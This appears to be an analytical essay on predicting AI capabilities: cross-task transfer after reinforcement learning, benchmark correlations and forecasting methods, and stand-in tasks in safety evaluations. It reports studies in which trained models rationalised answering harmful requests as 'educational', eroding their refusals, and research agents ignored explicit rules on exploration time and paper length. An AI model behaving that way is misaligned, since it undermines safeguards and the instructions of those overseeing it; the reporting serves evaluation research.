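Transfer is weaker when a model has to act over many turns. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a simple grid world. Training in one environment raised the score there by 15 to 65 points, while the average score in the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points.

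Across the 20 pairings of five environments, with training in one and testing in another, relative transfer ranges from −0.32 to 0.61, with a median of about 0.09. Both extremes involve the grid world. Training there lowered the success rate in the shop from 28.6% to 10.3%, the lowest relative transfer, while training in the shop raised the grid-world score from 67.0% to 79.2%, a relative transfer of 0.56. Transfer between the two differed by direction even though the agent had at most ten turns in either environment during training.

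The direction of the effect also differed between models. When Xi and colleagues repeated the grid-world training with a smaller model from the same family, its success rate in the shop rose from 15.3% to 28.4%.

Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Relative transfer from easy tasks to hard ones was between 0.64 and 0.94 in all five environments. In the shop, for example, success on hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training on easy ones, and to 81.4% after training on hard ones. Learning how the shop works evidently helped much more than practicing on tasks of the right difficulty.

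Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, come closest to studying resource requirements. They trained a Llama model from Meta in four environments and estimated how much information the agent has to take in and how difficult the planning is in each. In one environment, a simulated laboratory, the agent handles objects much as it would in a simulated household. Yet the model did better in the laboratory after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, than after training in the household.

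Sokoban and the laboratory had nearly equal planning scores (44.0 and 43.5) and fairly similar information scores (3,114 and 2,851), while the household's information score was only 1,572. This hints that similar demands might help transfer. Liu and colleagues instead argue that demanding environments are better training for everything else. Four environments are too few to tell which explanation is right, but one further experiment favors theirs. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, it did better in other environments, although the underlying tasks had not changed.

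Negative transfer can happen when a model learns a habit that doesn't work on other tasks. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks and games, attributes its worst cases to a default strategy that works in the training task but fails in the test task. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) found that training on one of three visual puzzles improved the model's performance on that puzzle but could make it worse at the others.

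Making the training problems harder can also reduce performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a set of easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on a mixture of domains largely avoided such losses in their experiments and in *PuzzleCraft*.

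Whether training on one subject appears to help or hurt performance on another can also depend on the order of training. In *When Domains Interact*, a copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science questions, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A copy trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%.

Ren and colleagues found that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after being trained to imitate long mathematics solutions. The models often justified answering, for example by reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before the training. Imitating the same solutions without the long reasoning weakened refusals much less, which suggests that the models had learned to work around obstacles in general, including their own refusals.

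This harm may not show up in the task the model practiced. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models to negotiate in six settings. Training on Marketplace, a price-bargaining setting, raised the score there to 0.838 but had almost no average effect on the other five. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trained a very small model on each of 95 tasks separately, and the tasks it mastered were no better for its other skills than those it had only partly learned. Even programming benchmarks may have less in common than they seem to. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a standard form of reinforcement learning improved scores on the benchmarks used for training but not on other programming benchmarks, while gains from two alternative methods did carry over.

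### What the model already knew

Language models improve at mathematics after almost any training, most likely because they had already learned a lot of it. Base models are trained on huge amounts of mathematics and code before these experiments begin, and further training may mainly bring out what they learned. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. If random rewards can produce such a gain, a gain in mathematics after training on logic is weak evidence that the two share a skill.

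The same explanation would account for why mathematics benefits from other training but often does little for other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* found that mathematics and programming were the least useful training domains. It attributes this to Qwen models having already seen so much of both that further practice only sharpens an existing skill.

Researchers can give an untrained model many attempts at each problem to check whether training adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. Cheng and colleagues found that their untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one on AIME when each had 64 attempts per problem. The untrained model could already solve those problems occasionally, and training raised its success rate, which is still a gain in competence for an evaluator. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, the untrained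 model did not catch up, so training probably taught it something new.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the share of very hard mathematics problems a 7B model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36% after the model was trained only on puzzles. This is impressive transfer, but a problem counts as solved even if the model fails 31 of the 32 attempts, which is far from competence.

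Relative transfer depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the two tasks. Ren and colleagues trained several models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME, whereas InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, went from 1.7% to 2.3%. Among Qwen3 models trained on the same mathematics solutions, the smallest gained little or got worse, and the largest improved broadly.

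Researchers are making an educated guess when they call logic puzzles unfamiliar to Qwen, because they don't know exactly what was in its training data. The models in these studies are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. If transfer keeps growing with capability, it could be considerably stronger in today's leading systems.

Strong transfer to several tasks does not guarantee transfer to another. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved lower limits on the accuracy of trained models. For tasks unlike those used in training, their guarantee requires a sample of the new tasks with known answers, so someone still has to test the model on them.

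### An experiment with matched tasks

None of these studies matched the training and test tasks for difficulty or resource requirements. Several used the same number of problems from each domain, but 5,000 logic problems and 5,000 science questions can differ in how long they take a person, how much a model writes in answering them and how often it succeeds. The shared ten-turn limit and the similar planning scores of Sokoban and the laboratory are coincidental, and each reflects only part of the resources a task requires.

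A better experiment would start with a model whose training data are public and choose many pairs of tasks that are rare in those data. In half the pairs, both tasks would take skilled people the same time, require about the same number of tokens and have the same initial success rate, say 30%. In the other half, one task would require much more time and many more tokens than the other. Each half would include pairs with similar content and pairs with almost no content in common.

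For each pair of tasks, researchers would train one copy of the model on A and another on B, with equal numbers of examples and equal computation. They would give a third copy no further training and a fourth a placebo, such as training on A with random rewards. Suppose the placebo raises the score on B from 40% to 42% in the example at the start of this section. Subtracting its effect changes relative transfer from 0.3 to (46 − 42)/(60 − 42), or about 0.22. Researchers would repeat the training several times to estimate how much of the remaining difference is due to chance, and test each copy with several answer formats to see how much depends on presentation.

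If equal resource requirements themselves improve transfer, it should be stronger in the matched pairs than in unmatched pairs whose content is just as similar. Xi and colleagues partly answer this question, since they found strong transfer between easy and hard tasks with similar content. These studies don't test pairs that require the same resources but have little else in common, which matter most for inferring competence from equal resource requirements.

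## Predicting results on a new task from a few measurements

An evaluator can use results on one task to forecast results on another without knowing why the two go together. How much this helps depends on how strongly they correlate. With no other information, the best guess for a new model is the average score on the task, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the scores, s. A straight-line prediction from a second task, which correlates with the first at r, reduces the error to:

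remaining error = s × √(1 − r²)

The median correlation between popular benchmarks is about 0.73. Predicting scores on a new task from a benchmark with that correlation leaves 68% of the error you would get by guessing the average score every time. If scores on the new task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error falls from 20 points to about 14. With a correlation of 0.9, 44% of the error remains, or about 9 points.

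Measuring more tasks helps, but only up to a limit. Suppose K benchmarks all correlate at r with the new task and with one another. Together they explain this share of the variance in its scores:

R² = K × r² / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

If r is 0.73, one benchmark explains 53% of the variance, five explain 68%, and an unlimited number would explain 73%. The remaining error is s × √(1 − R²), which is 57% of s with five benchmarks and 52% with an unlimited number. Adding benchmarks measures what they have in common more precisely, but the new task also depends on something that none of them measures. To reduce that part of the error, an evaluator has to find a more closely related test or try the task itself.

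### Testing a prediction method

These formulas assume that the evaluator knows the true correlations. In practice, the correlations are estimated from models that have already been tested, and a method can fit those models well but fail on the next one. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compared the accuracy expected from estimated correlations with the accuracy of the actual predictions. He chose five of the 57 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU and used them to predict the rest. With correlations estimated from thousands of models, the expected R² was 0.921, and the actual R² on models left out of the estimate was 0.920. On a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with about two-thirds of the scores missing, the expected R² was 0.756 but the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than guessing the average.

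A fair test of a prediction method excludes from the fitting data whatever will be new when people use the method. For a new task, this means excluding whole benchmarks, as in the hardest test of ADeLe's predictor. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so a method's accuracy in predicting one from the others is weak evidence of its accuracy on another developer's model. To test whether a method can forecast future models' results, researchers have to fit it to older models and predict the results of later ones.

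Some tests of prediction methods are much easier than others. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used a tenth of the questions in six benchmarks to predict the full scores of model families left out of the fitting. The best method was off by about 1.5 points on average. But the sampled questions came from the same benchmarks as the scores, so the result applies to new models, not new tasks. Smola also left out model families and found that their scores were usually harder to predict. When he chose benchmarks without considering a particular group of tasks, they predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did.

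Predicting which models will do best can be easier than predicting their scores. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a given task, ranked models almost as well without results from modern model families in its training data as with them, although the drop in ranking quality varied by family.

### Observational scaling laws

Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will shrink as they train it with more computation. Its scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and can differ between models trained with the same amount of computation. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on text from the same sources, mixed in different proportions. At equal computation, the two series scored differently on tasks such as HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts what happens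 next in everyday situations.

Ruan and colleagues had proposed a different approach in 2024, called observational scaling laws, which uses published results for existing models instead of training new ones. They extracted a few components from the models' scores on standard benchmarks, much as the studies of the general factor do, and used them to relate training computation to performance on other tasks. This lets researchers combine model families trained on different data, but every model needs scores on the same benchmarks.

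Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, removed this restriction with a method called BenchPress, which can start from whatever scores a model has. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the table filled in. BenchPress first replaces a percentage score p with log(p / (100 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. It then predicts each missing score as a sum:

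overall average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + correction

The correction is calculated from two numbers per model and two per benchmark. With it, the predictions can show one model as better at coding and another as better at mathematics, even if their averages are the same.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is good, given that running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than five points. BenchPress also ranked 92% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 84% when closer pairs were included. GPT-5.5 predicted scores better, with a median error of 3.5 points, when it was given the scores of five similar models along with the names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names,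 its error rose to 4.7 points, so its predictions had probably relied partly on memorized information about those models and benchmarks.

A stricter test covered 27 models and fitted BenchPress only to models released before each one. The median error was 4.8 points when BenchPress was given five of the new model's scores, and 2.6 points when it was given ten. These figures understate the typical error on the scores BenchPress had to predict, because they count every known score as a prediction with no error. Suppose a model has 25 scores and BenchPress is given ten of them. Ten of the 25 errors are then zero, so the median is only the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. Part of the improvement from five known scores to ten therefore comes from counting more zeros.

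### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler equation with a single capability for each model. It is an item response model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is steep if a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training computation, so any trend over time had to come from the scores.

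The benchmarks don't all need to have been run on the same models, as long as there is enough overlap between the sets of models. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. One model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 2 units below. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units more difficult. If a newer model has been run only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It must then be 3 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so the equation predicts a score of 95% there.

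If only one model had been tested on both benchmarks, the estimated gap in difficulty between them would also reflect that model's peculiarities. A model unusually bad at the hard benchmark, for example, would make the estimated gap too large and the prediction for the newer model too high. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer.

They checked the scale against an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. Using only the science benchmark GPQA Diamond gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of the 18 did better than the combined scale, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, too few to be convincing.

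With an R² of 0.85, the typical error in the logarithm of the horizon is still √0.15, or 39%, of what it would be from guessing the average every time. If horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, predictions would typically be wrong by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The models also span several generations, so the result is only weak evidence that the scale can distinguish two models released in the same month.

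The prediction errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a developer's last few models have all beaten their coding predictions by a similar amount, an evaluator can reasonably raise the coding forecast for its next model.

This method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, the overall index mentioned earlier. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. When the index started, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. New results can change older models' index scores, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together.

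### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive at 100 and at 140. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rejects this, arguing that the size of a unit depends on the curve researchers choose to relate capability to scores, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well.

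The amount of capability that a rise in score represents depends on the curve researchers choose. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve in the equation above makes a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each worth about one unit of capability. With the cumulative normal curve, the second rise is worth only about three-quarters as much as the first. Both curves are conventional, and both put the scores in the same order. The author adds that if each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

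The benchmarks change along with the models. Those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new models were trained to do. The essay suggests that this could explain at least part of the faster progress the index shows since 2024. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but the essay attributes that to a similar change in the tasks, so the two measures may not confirm each other.

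The objection matters little for predicting scores within the range of the data, because the equation uses the same curve to convert capability back into scores. The order of the models also depends little on the units. But the objection does matter for forecasts that treat equal gains on the index as equal gains in something else. If a five-point gain last year let models handle much longer office tasks, another five-point gain need not bring as large an improvement.

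### Whether a benchmark's name predicts anything

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, August 2026) tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict how a model will handle everyday situations. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. Those tasks included recognizing sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what someone with a false belief would think.

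Some of the correlations were high. WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but this fell to 0.35 when the researchers used a version with reworded sentences. Most of the reliable positive correlations involved the false-belief task and TRIP, a test of reasoning about physical events. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on one of the eight tasks.

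Two tasks can correlate just because better models do better at both. Researchers check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely A and B would correlate among models with equal general capability, g:

partial r = (r(A, B) − r(A, g) × r(B, g)) / √((1 − r(A, g)²) × (1 − r(B, g)²))

If scores on tasks A and B correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with general capability at 0.8, their partial correlation controlling for general capability is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. Among equally capable models, a model's score on A would therefore hardly help to predict its score on B.

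Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks that test grammar, mathematics and science. None of the correlations remained statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that common sense adds nothing beyond these factors, because 23 models are few for so many adjustments and some of the partial correlations were still large.

The commonsense scores did seem to improve predictions for unseen families. Using only model size and the three other benchmarks, R² was −0.28 for accuracy on the false-belief task and 0.04 on TRIP. The best predictors that also used commonsense scores reached 0.48 and 0.45. For sarcasm and for a test of inferring emotions, every predictor did worse than guessing the average. The emotion test had only 31 questions, so the measured score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically be off by 9 percentage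 points by chance, and no predictor can forecast that error.

Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from the area they were supposed to test than with tasks from other areas. The models were mostly older and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not apply to today's leading systems. An evaluator would still need to check that a commonsense benchmark predicts a particular task before relying on it.

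### Learning from problems that every model solves

All these methods fail on saturated benchmarks, where models' scores barely differ, but the models' written solutions may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether those solutions could predict performance on harder problems.

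The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release, and if the three strongest models from one half-year all solved a problem, they treated it as saturated for the next half-year's models. They used an item response model to measure each new model's true ability on the remaining, harder problems, then tried to predict that ability from the new model's correct solutions to the saturated ones. The problems covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

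The best method used a language model as a judge. The judge read two correct solutions to the same problem, usually including the models' reasoning and use of tools, and decided which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders. The researchers converted its choices into a difference in ability:

new model's ability = old model's ability + log((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) / k

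Here k measures how reliably the judge's choices reflect differences in ability. The researchers estimated it from comparisons between older models of known ability. Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 30 of 40 comparisons and k is 0.8. The logarithm of 31/11 is 1.04, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 1.3, so the new model should be about 1.3 units more capable than the old one. The researchers averaged these estimates over the older models and the benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge was more reliable.

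For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26. Assigning every new model the average ability of the older ones gave 1.37, which is 5.3 times as large. Taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 1.17 units to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. The comparison also favors the judge, since anyone who follows AI would expect new models to be better than the old average. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

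Other ways of using the solutions worked less well. Scoring each one from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length gave 0.86. On one physics question, both models answered correctly and the judge gave each a 6. When it compared the two solutions directly, the judge twice preferred the more capable model's because its derivation was fuller, and both times it missed a mistake in that derivation. The judge picked the right model, but it seems to have rewarded the presence of a proof more than its quality.

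#### Coding predicts mathematics, but not the reverse

The researchers also used solutions from one field to predict ability in another. They kept the judge's choices but calibrated them with the older models' abilities in the second field. The table shows the squared errors:

| Ability predicted | Old models' average | Solutions from the same field | Coding or cybersecurity solutions | Mathematics or science solutions |
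|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.59 to 2.52 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.94 to 1.16 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – |

Solutions in coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those fields' own solutions did. Mathematics and science solutions did not predict ability in coding and cybersecurity significantly better than the old models' average did, and mathematics solutions predicted coding ability worse than that average.

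Correlation is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that solutions in some fields reveal more about the model than others. In coding and cybersecurity, a model acts over many steps, uses tools and has to deal with unexpected results. A mathematics solution consists almost entirely of reasoning, so a judge can't see how the model would handle a failed command. But the study didn't compare tasks with and without tools in the same field, so the difference could also be related to the subjects themselves.

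Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, which could limit the method. Even with reasoning hidden, though, the judge's predictions of coding ability were more accurate than the old models' average for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### When the models change

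The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models in the test by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three other new models. Hiding the reasoning from the judges only reduced the error to 3.37, so the length or unfamiliarity of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the underestimates.

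Using older models for the calibration also made the predictions worse. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, but 10.39 with reference models from 2023. Having the judge read more solutions sometimes increased the error, probably because a judge's consistent biases don't average out.

The results were also weaker under a stricter definition of saturation. In the main test, a problem counted as saturated if the three strongest older models had solved it, even if a weaker model had failed it. The judge's error in that test was 19% of the error from using the old average. When every model had to solve every problem, the figure rose to 49%, and in science the judge did slightly worse than the old average. Comparing solutions therefore seems most useful for coding and cybersecurity, when the reference models are recent and of a similar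 kind.

### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator should start by defining the new task and its conditions. If earlier models have tried the task, the evaluator can use their results to find which cheaper tests predict performance on it. The best test is the one whose predictions have the lowest error on models left out of the fitting, regardless of its name or how long its questions take people.

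With several new tasks to predict, choosing the tests that are best individually can be wasteful. Suppose three candidate tests have these correlations with three kinds of office work:

| Test | Spreadsheets | Email | Scheduling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

A and B have the highest totals, but both mainly predict spreadsheet work. Smola recommends counting only the best predictor of each task among the chosen tests. Under that rule, the pair A and B scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9 and the pair A and C scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, so the evaluator should run A and C.

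Choosing tests carefully matters most when the evaluator can run only one or two. On a collection of 56 tasks for models that represent text as numbers, Smola's method achieved an R² of 0.66 with one task, compared with 0.50 for a random choice. With five tasks, the figures were 0.77 and 0.74. Tests also differ in price, so it helps to compare what each one adds per dollar. When the evaluator could use only 1% of MMLU's questions, accounting for the number of questions in each subject raised R² from 0.37 to 0.84. With too few past results to estimate correlations, an elaborate selection method is unlikely to beat a random choice.

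The tests should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. In the item response model, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 95%, so one question of medium difficulty provides about as much information as five easy ones. Epoch AI follows a similar rule for its field-specific indices, which require at least two scores between 5% and 95%.

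If no model has tried the new task, the evaluator can't estimate how results on it correlate with results on other tests. Ratings of the abilities the task demands, such as ADeLe's, can suggest which tests to use, but the evaluator should also test the model on a small sample of the task itself. For the expense claim, the sample could be ten claims with different receipts and complications, rather than ten attempts at one claim.

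The evaluator can then combine the forecast with the sample. Suppose other tests predict that the model will succeed on 80% of expense claims, and past forecasts of this kind had a typical error of 15 points. The model succeeds on five of the ten claims, which gives an estimate of 50% with a typical error of about 16 points. Weighting each estimate by one divided by its squared error gives:

(80/15² + 50/16²) / (1/15² + 1/16²) ≈ 66%

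The combined estimate is typically off by about 11 points. Ten direct attempts therefore count nearly as much as all the other tests together.

The errors of earlier forecasts are a better basis for the stated uncertainty than how well the method fits its own data. One simple way to use them, called conformal prediction, is to collect forecasts for tasks and models left out of the fitting and sort their errors by size. With 19 such errors, the 18th-smallest gives the margin for a 90% interval. If that error is 25 points, a forecast of 66% becomes a range from 41% to 91%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also use this method to calibrate 90% intervals, taking into account how much data they have and how much several prediction methods disagree.

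An interval like this is valid only if the new case resembles the earlier ones. When a developer introduces a new training method, as happened with reasoning models, the prediction errors may be much larger than they were in the earlier cases. The evaluator should then say that the interval probably understates the uncertainty, and test more of the new task directly.

Even an accurate forecast of average success can't establish that a model is reliable enough to work alone. If a job requires 98% success, a model that falls just short would still pass 50 independent tasks in a row about 36% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 149 straight successes. A 99% requirement would take about 299, in line with METR's estimate of 300.

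## Released systems, and stand-in tasks in safety decisions

When a developer releases a new AI system, outsiders can check which abilities improved together. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting software security flaws. The two skills are closely related, and an attacker needs both.

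Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found strong evidence of a jump only in exploiting flaws. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test this skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws. The selected organizations reported many more serious flaws after getting the model, but they received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In one heavily audited program that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

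This doesn't prove that the model's ability to find flaws stayed the same. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at it, in which case the two skills arrived at different times. Gains also varied by type of test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

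### Engineering without research

AI research combines engineering with choosing what to try and judging what the results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests all of this work together using "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't have read the answer, and the graders know the problem better than an ordinary reviewer would.

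The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they show that an agent can build and run experiments without producing acceptable research.

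Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar pattern when it had agents improve a training task without internet access. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. The models also differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Engineering skill therefore seems to be a poor predictor of skill in other parts of research, as METR's tests of judgment also suggest.

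### Abilities that carried over widely

Other cases suggest the opposite. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialized AI models, but general-purpose language models can also help by reasoning about which changes to a protein might work and by writing code to run the specialized models.

Whether such an ability is useful depends on the success rate the job requires. A 10% success rate would be far too low for filing expense claims, but a laboratory can make many of a model's designs and keep the ones that work. If each design independently has a 10% chance of binding to its target, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

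Language models can also control robots to some extent, for example by writing programs that combine movements the robot can already make. This is impressive for models trained mainly on text, since movement is one of the skills that should be hard to automate according to Moravec's paradox. But the models are still far from competent at most physical jobs, and other software often handles the movements themselves.

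Outsiders rarely know how much of such an ability comes from training transfer. A developer may have trained its models on protein data or robot control, and the new ability would then come less from their general skills.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

Counting the cases on each side would not reliably show how often related abilities arrive together, because researchers and journalists mostly write about surprises. Companies announce new abilities and critics look for gaps, but few people write about a model that got slightly better at two similar tasks.

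Suppose a new system improves on 1,000 pairs of related tasks, and the two abilities arrive together in 900 pairs and separately in the other 100. If people report half of the separate arrivals but only 2% of the joint ones, readers see 50 separate arrivals and 18 joint ones. Almost three-quarters of the reported cases are separate arrivals, although the true share is 10%. If people prefer to report impressive successes instead, the reported cases could be just as misleading in the other direction.

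The timing of releases and tests also gives a false impression of when abilities developed. Abilities that develop months apart inside a company can reach the public in the same release, and an existing ability can seem new because nobody had tested for it before. One model name can also cover versions of different strength. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking because they had seen results for an early version, but the version that organizations received in April was much stronger. Some of the first benchmarks were also close to saturated, which hid the difference.

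To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list the pairs of tasks before a release, decide what counts as success, and publish every result. To learn anything about equal resource requirements, they would also have to match the tasks in each pair by the resources they require. None of these cases included that matching. The cases are still useful as counterexamples, because one clear example of a system with one ability but not the other disproves the claim that the first always brings the second.

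### Testing a substitute for the dangerous task

Evaluators use stand-in tasks when the task they care about is too costly, dangerous or slow to test directly. Nobody should ask a model to build a real weapon, for example, and it would be very expensive to let one run a company's research for a year.

METR (2026) used several stand-in tasks in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 to help judge how far the model could automate AI research. In one, an agent had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a limited version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a third tested conceptual reasoning. METR had ten business days to run the tasks. It gave more weight to information from Anthropic than to the results, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

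One field can also stand in for others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, the company evaluates this ability only in AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. The implied argument is that a model unable to automate AI research is unlikely to automate research in a field that suits it less.

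Developers don't assume that success in one dangerous field implies success in all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### The argument from failure

The usual argument for safety is that a system fails the easier task, so it can't do the dangerous one. It is valid if three premises are true:

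- The stand-in really is easier for the system.
- The dangerous task requires the abilities that the stand-in tests.
- The system tried its best, with good tools and enough time.

Reductions between mathematical problems use the same logic. If 3SUM has no fast solution, then neither does the problem of finding three points on a line. Computer scientists can prove such a link, but evaluators have to judge whether one exists between two tasks for an AI system.

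The argument is therefore better treated as a matter of probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do the dangerous task. A stand-in is good evidence if models that can do the dangerous task almost always pass it and other models often fail. If capable models fail 5% of the time and other models fail 60% of the time, the chance that the model is capable after a failure is:

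(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.9%

The table compares this stand-in with two others, using the same 10% starting point. All the numbers are invented.

| Stand-in | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after failure | Chance of danger after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and closely related | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Easy but loosely related | 60% | 40% | 6.9% | 14% |
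| Very hard | 50% | 2% | 5.4% | 74% |

Failing the loosely related task lowers the estimate only from 10% to 6.9%, because many dangerous models would fail it too.

### How the premises fail

People usually judge whether a stand-in task is easier than the dangerous one by imagining how hard it would be for them. Models can do advanced work and still miscount the objects in a picture, so failure at a task that looks easy may reveal little about a model's ability to do a harder one. Assuming a stand-in is easier because it takes humans less time than the dangerous task can lead to the same mistake.

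The system may also have another way to do the dangerous task. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, models that couldn't write out a long solution could write a program that printed it. An evaluator who forbids tools in the stand-in task would wrongly conclude that such a model couldn't solve large puzzles in ordinary use.

Harm can also occur before a system can do the whole dangerous task. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could automate all of it, and that this speedup could also contribute to the danger. Showing that a model can't replace a research team doesn't rule out this risk.

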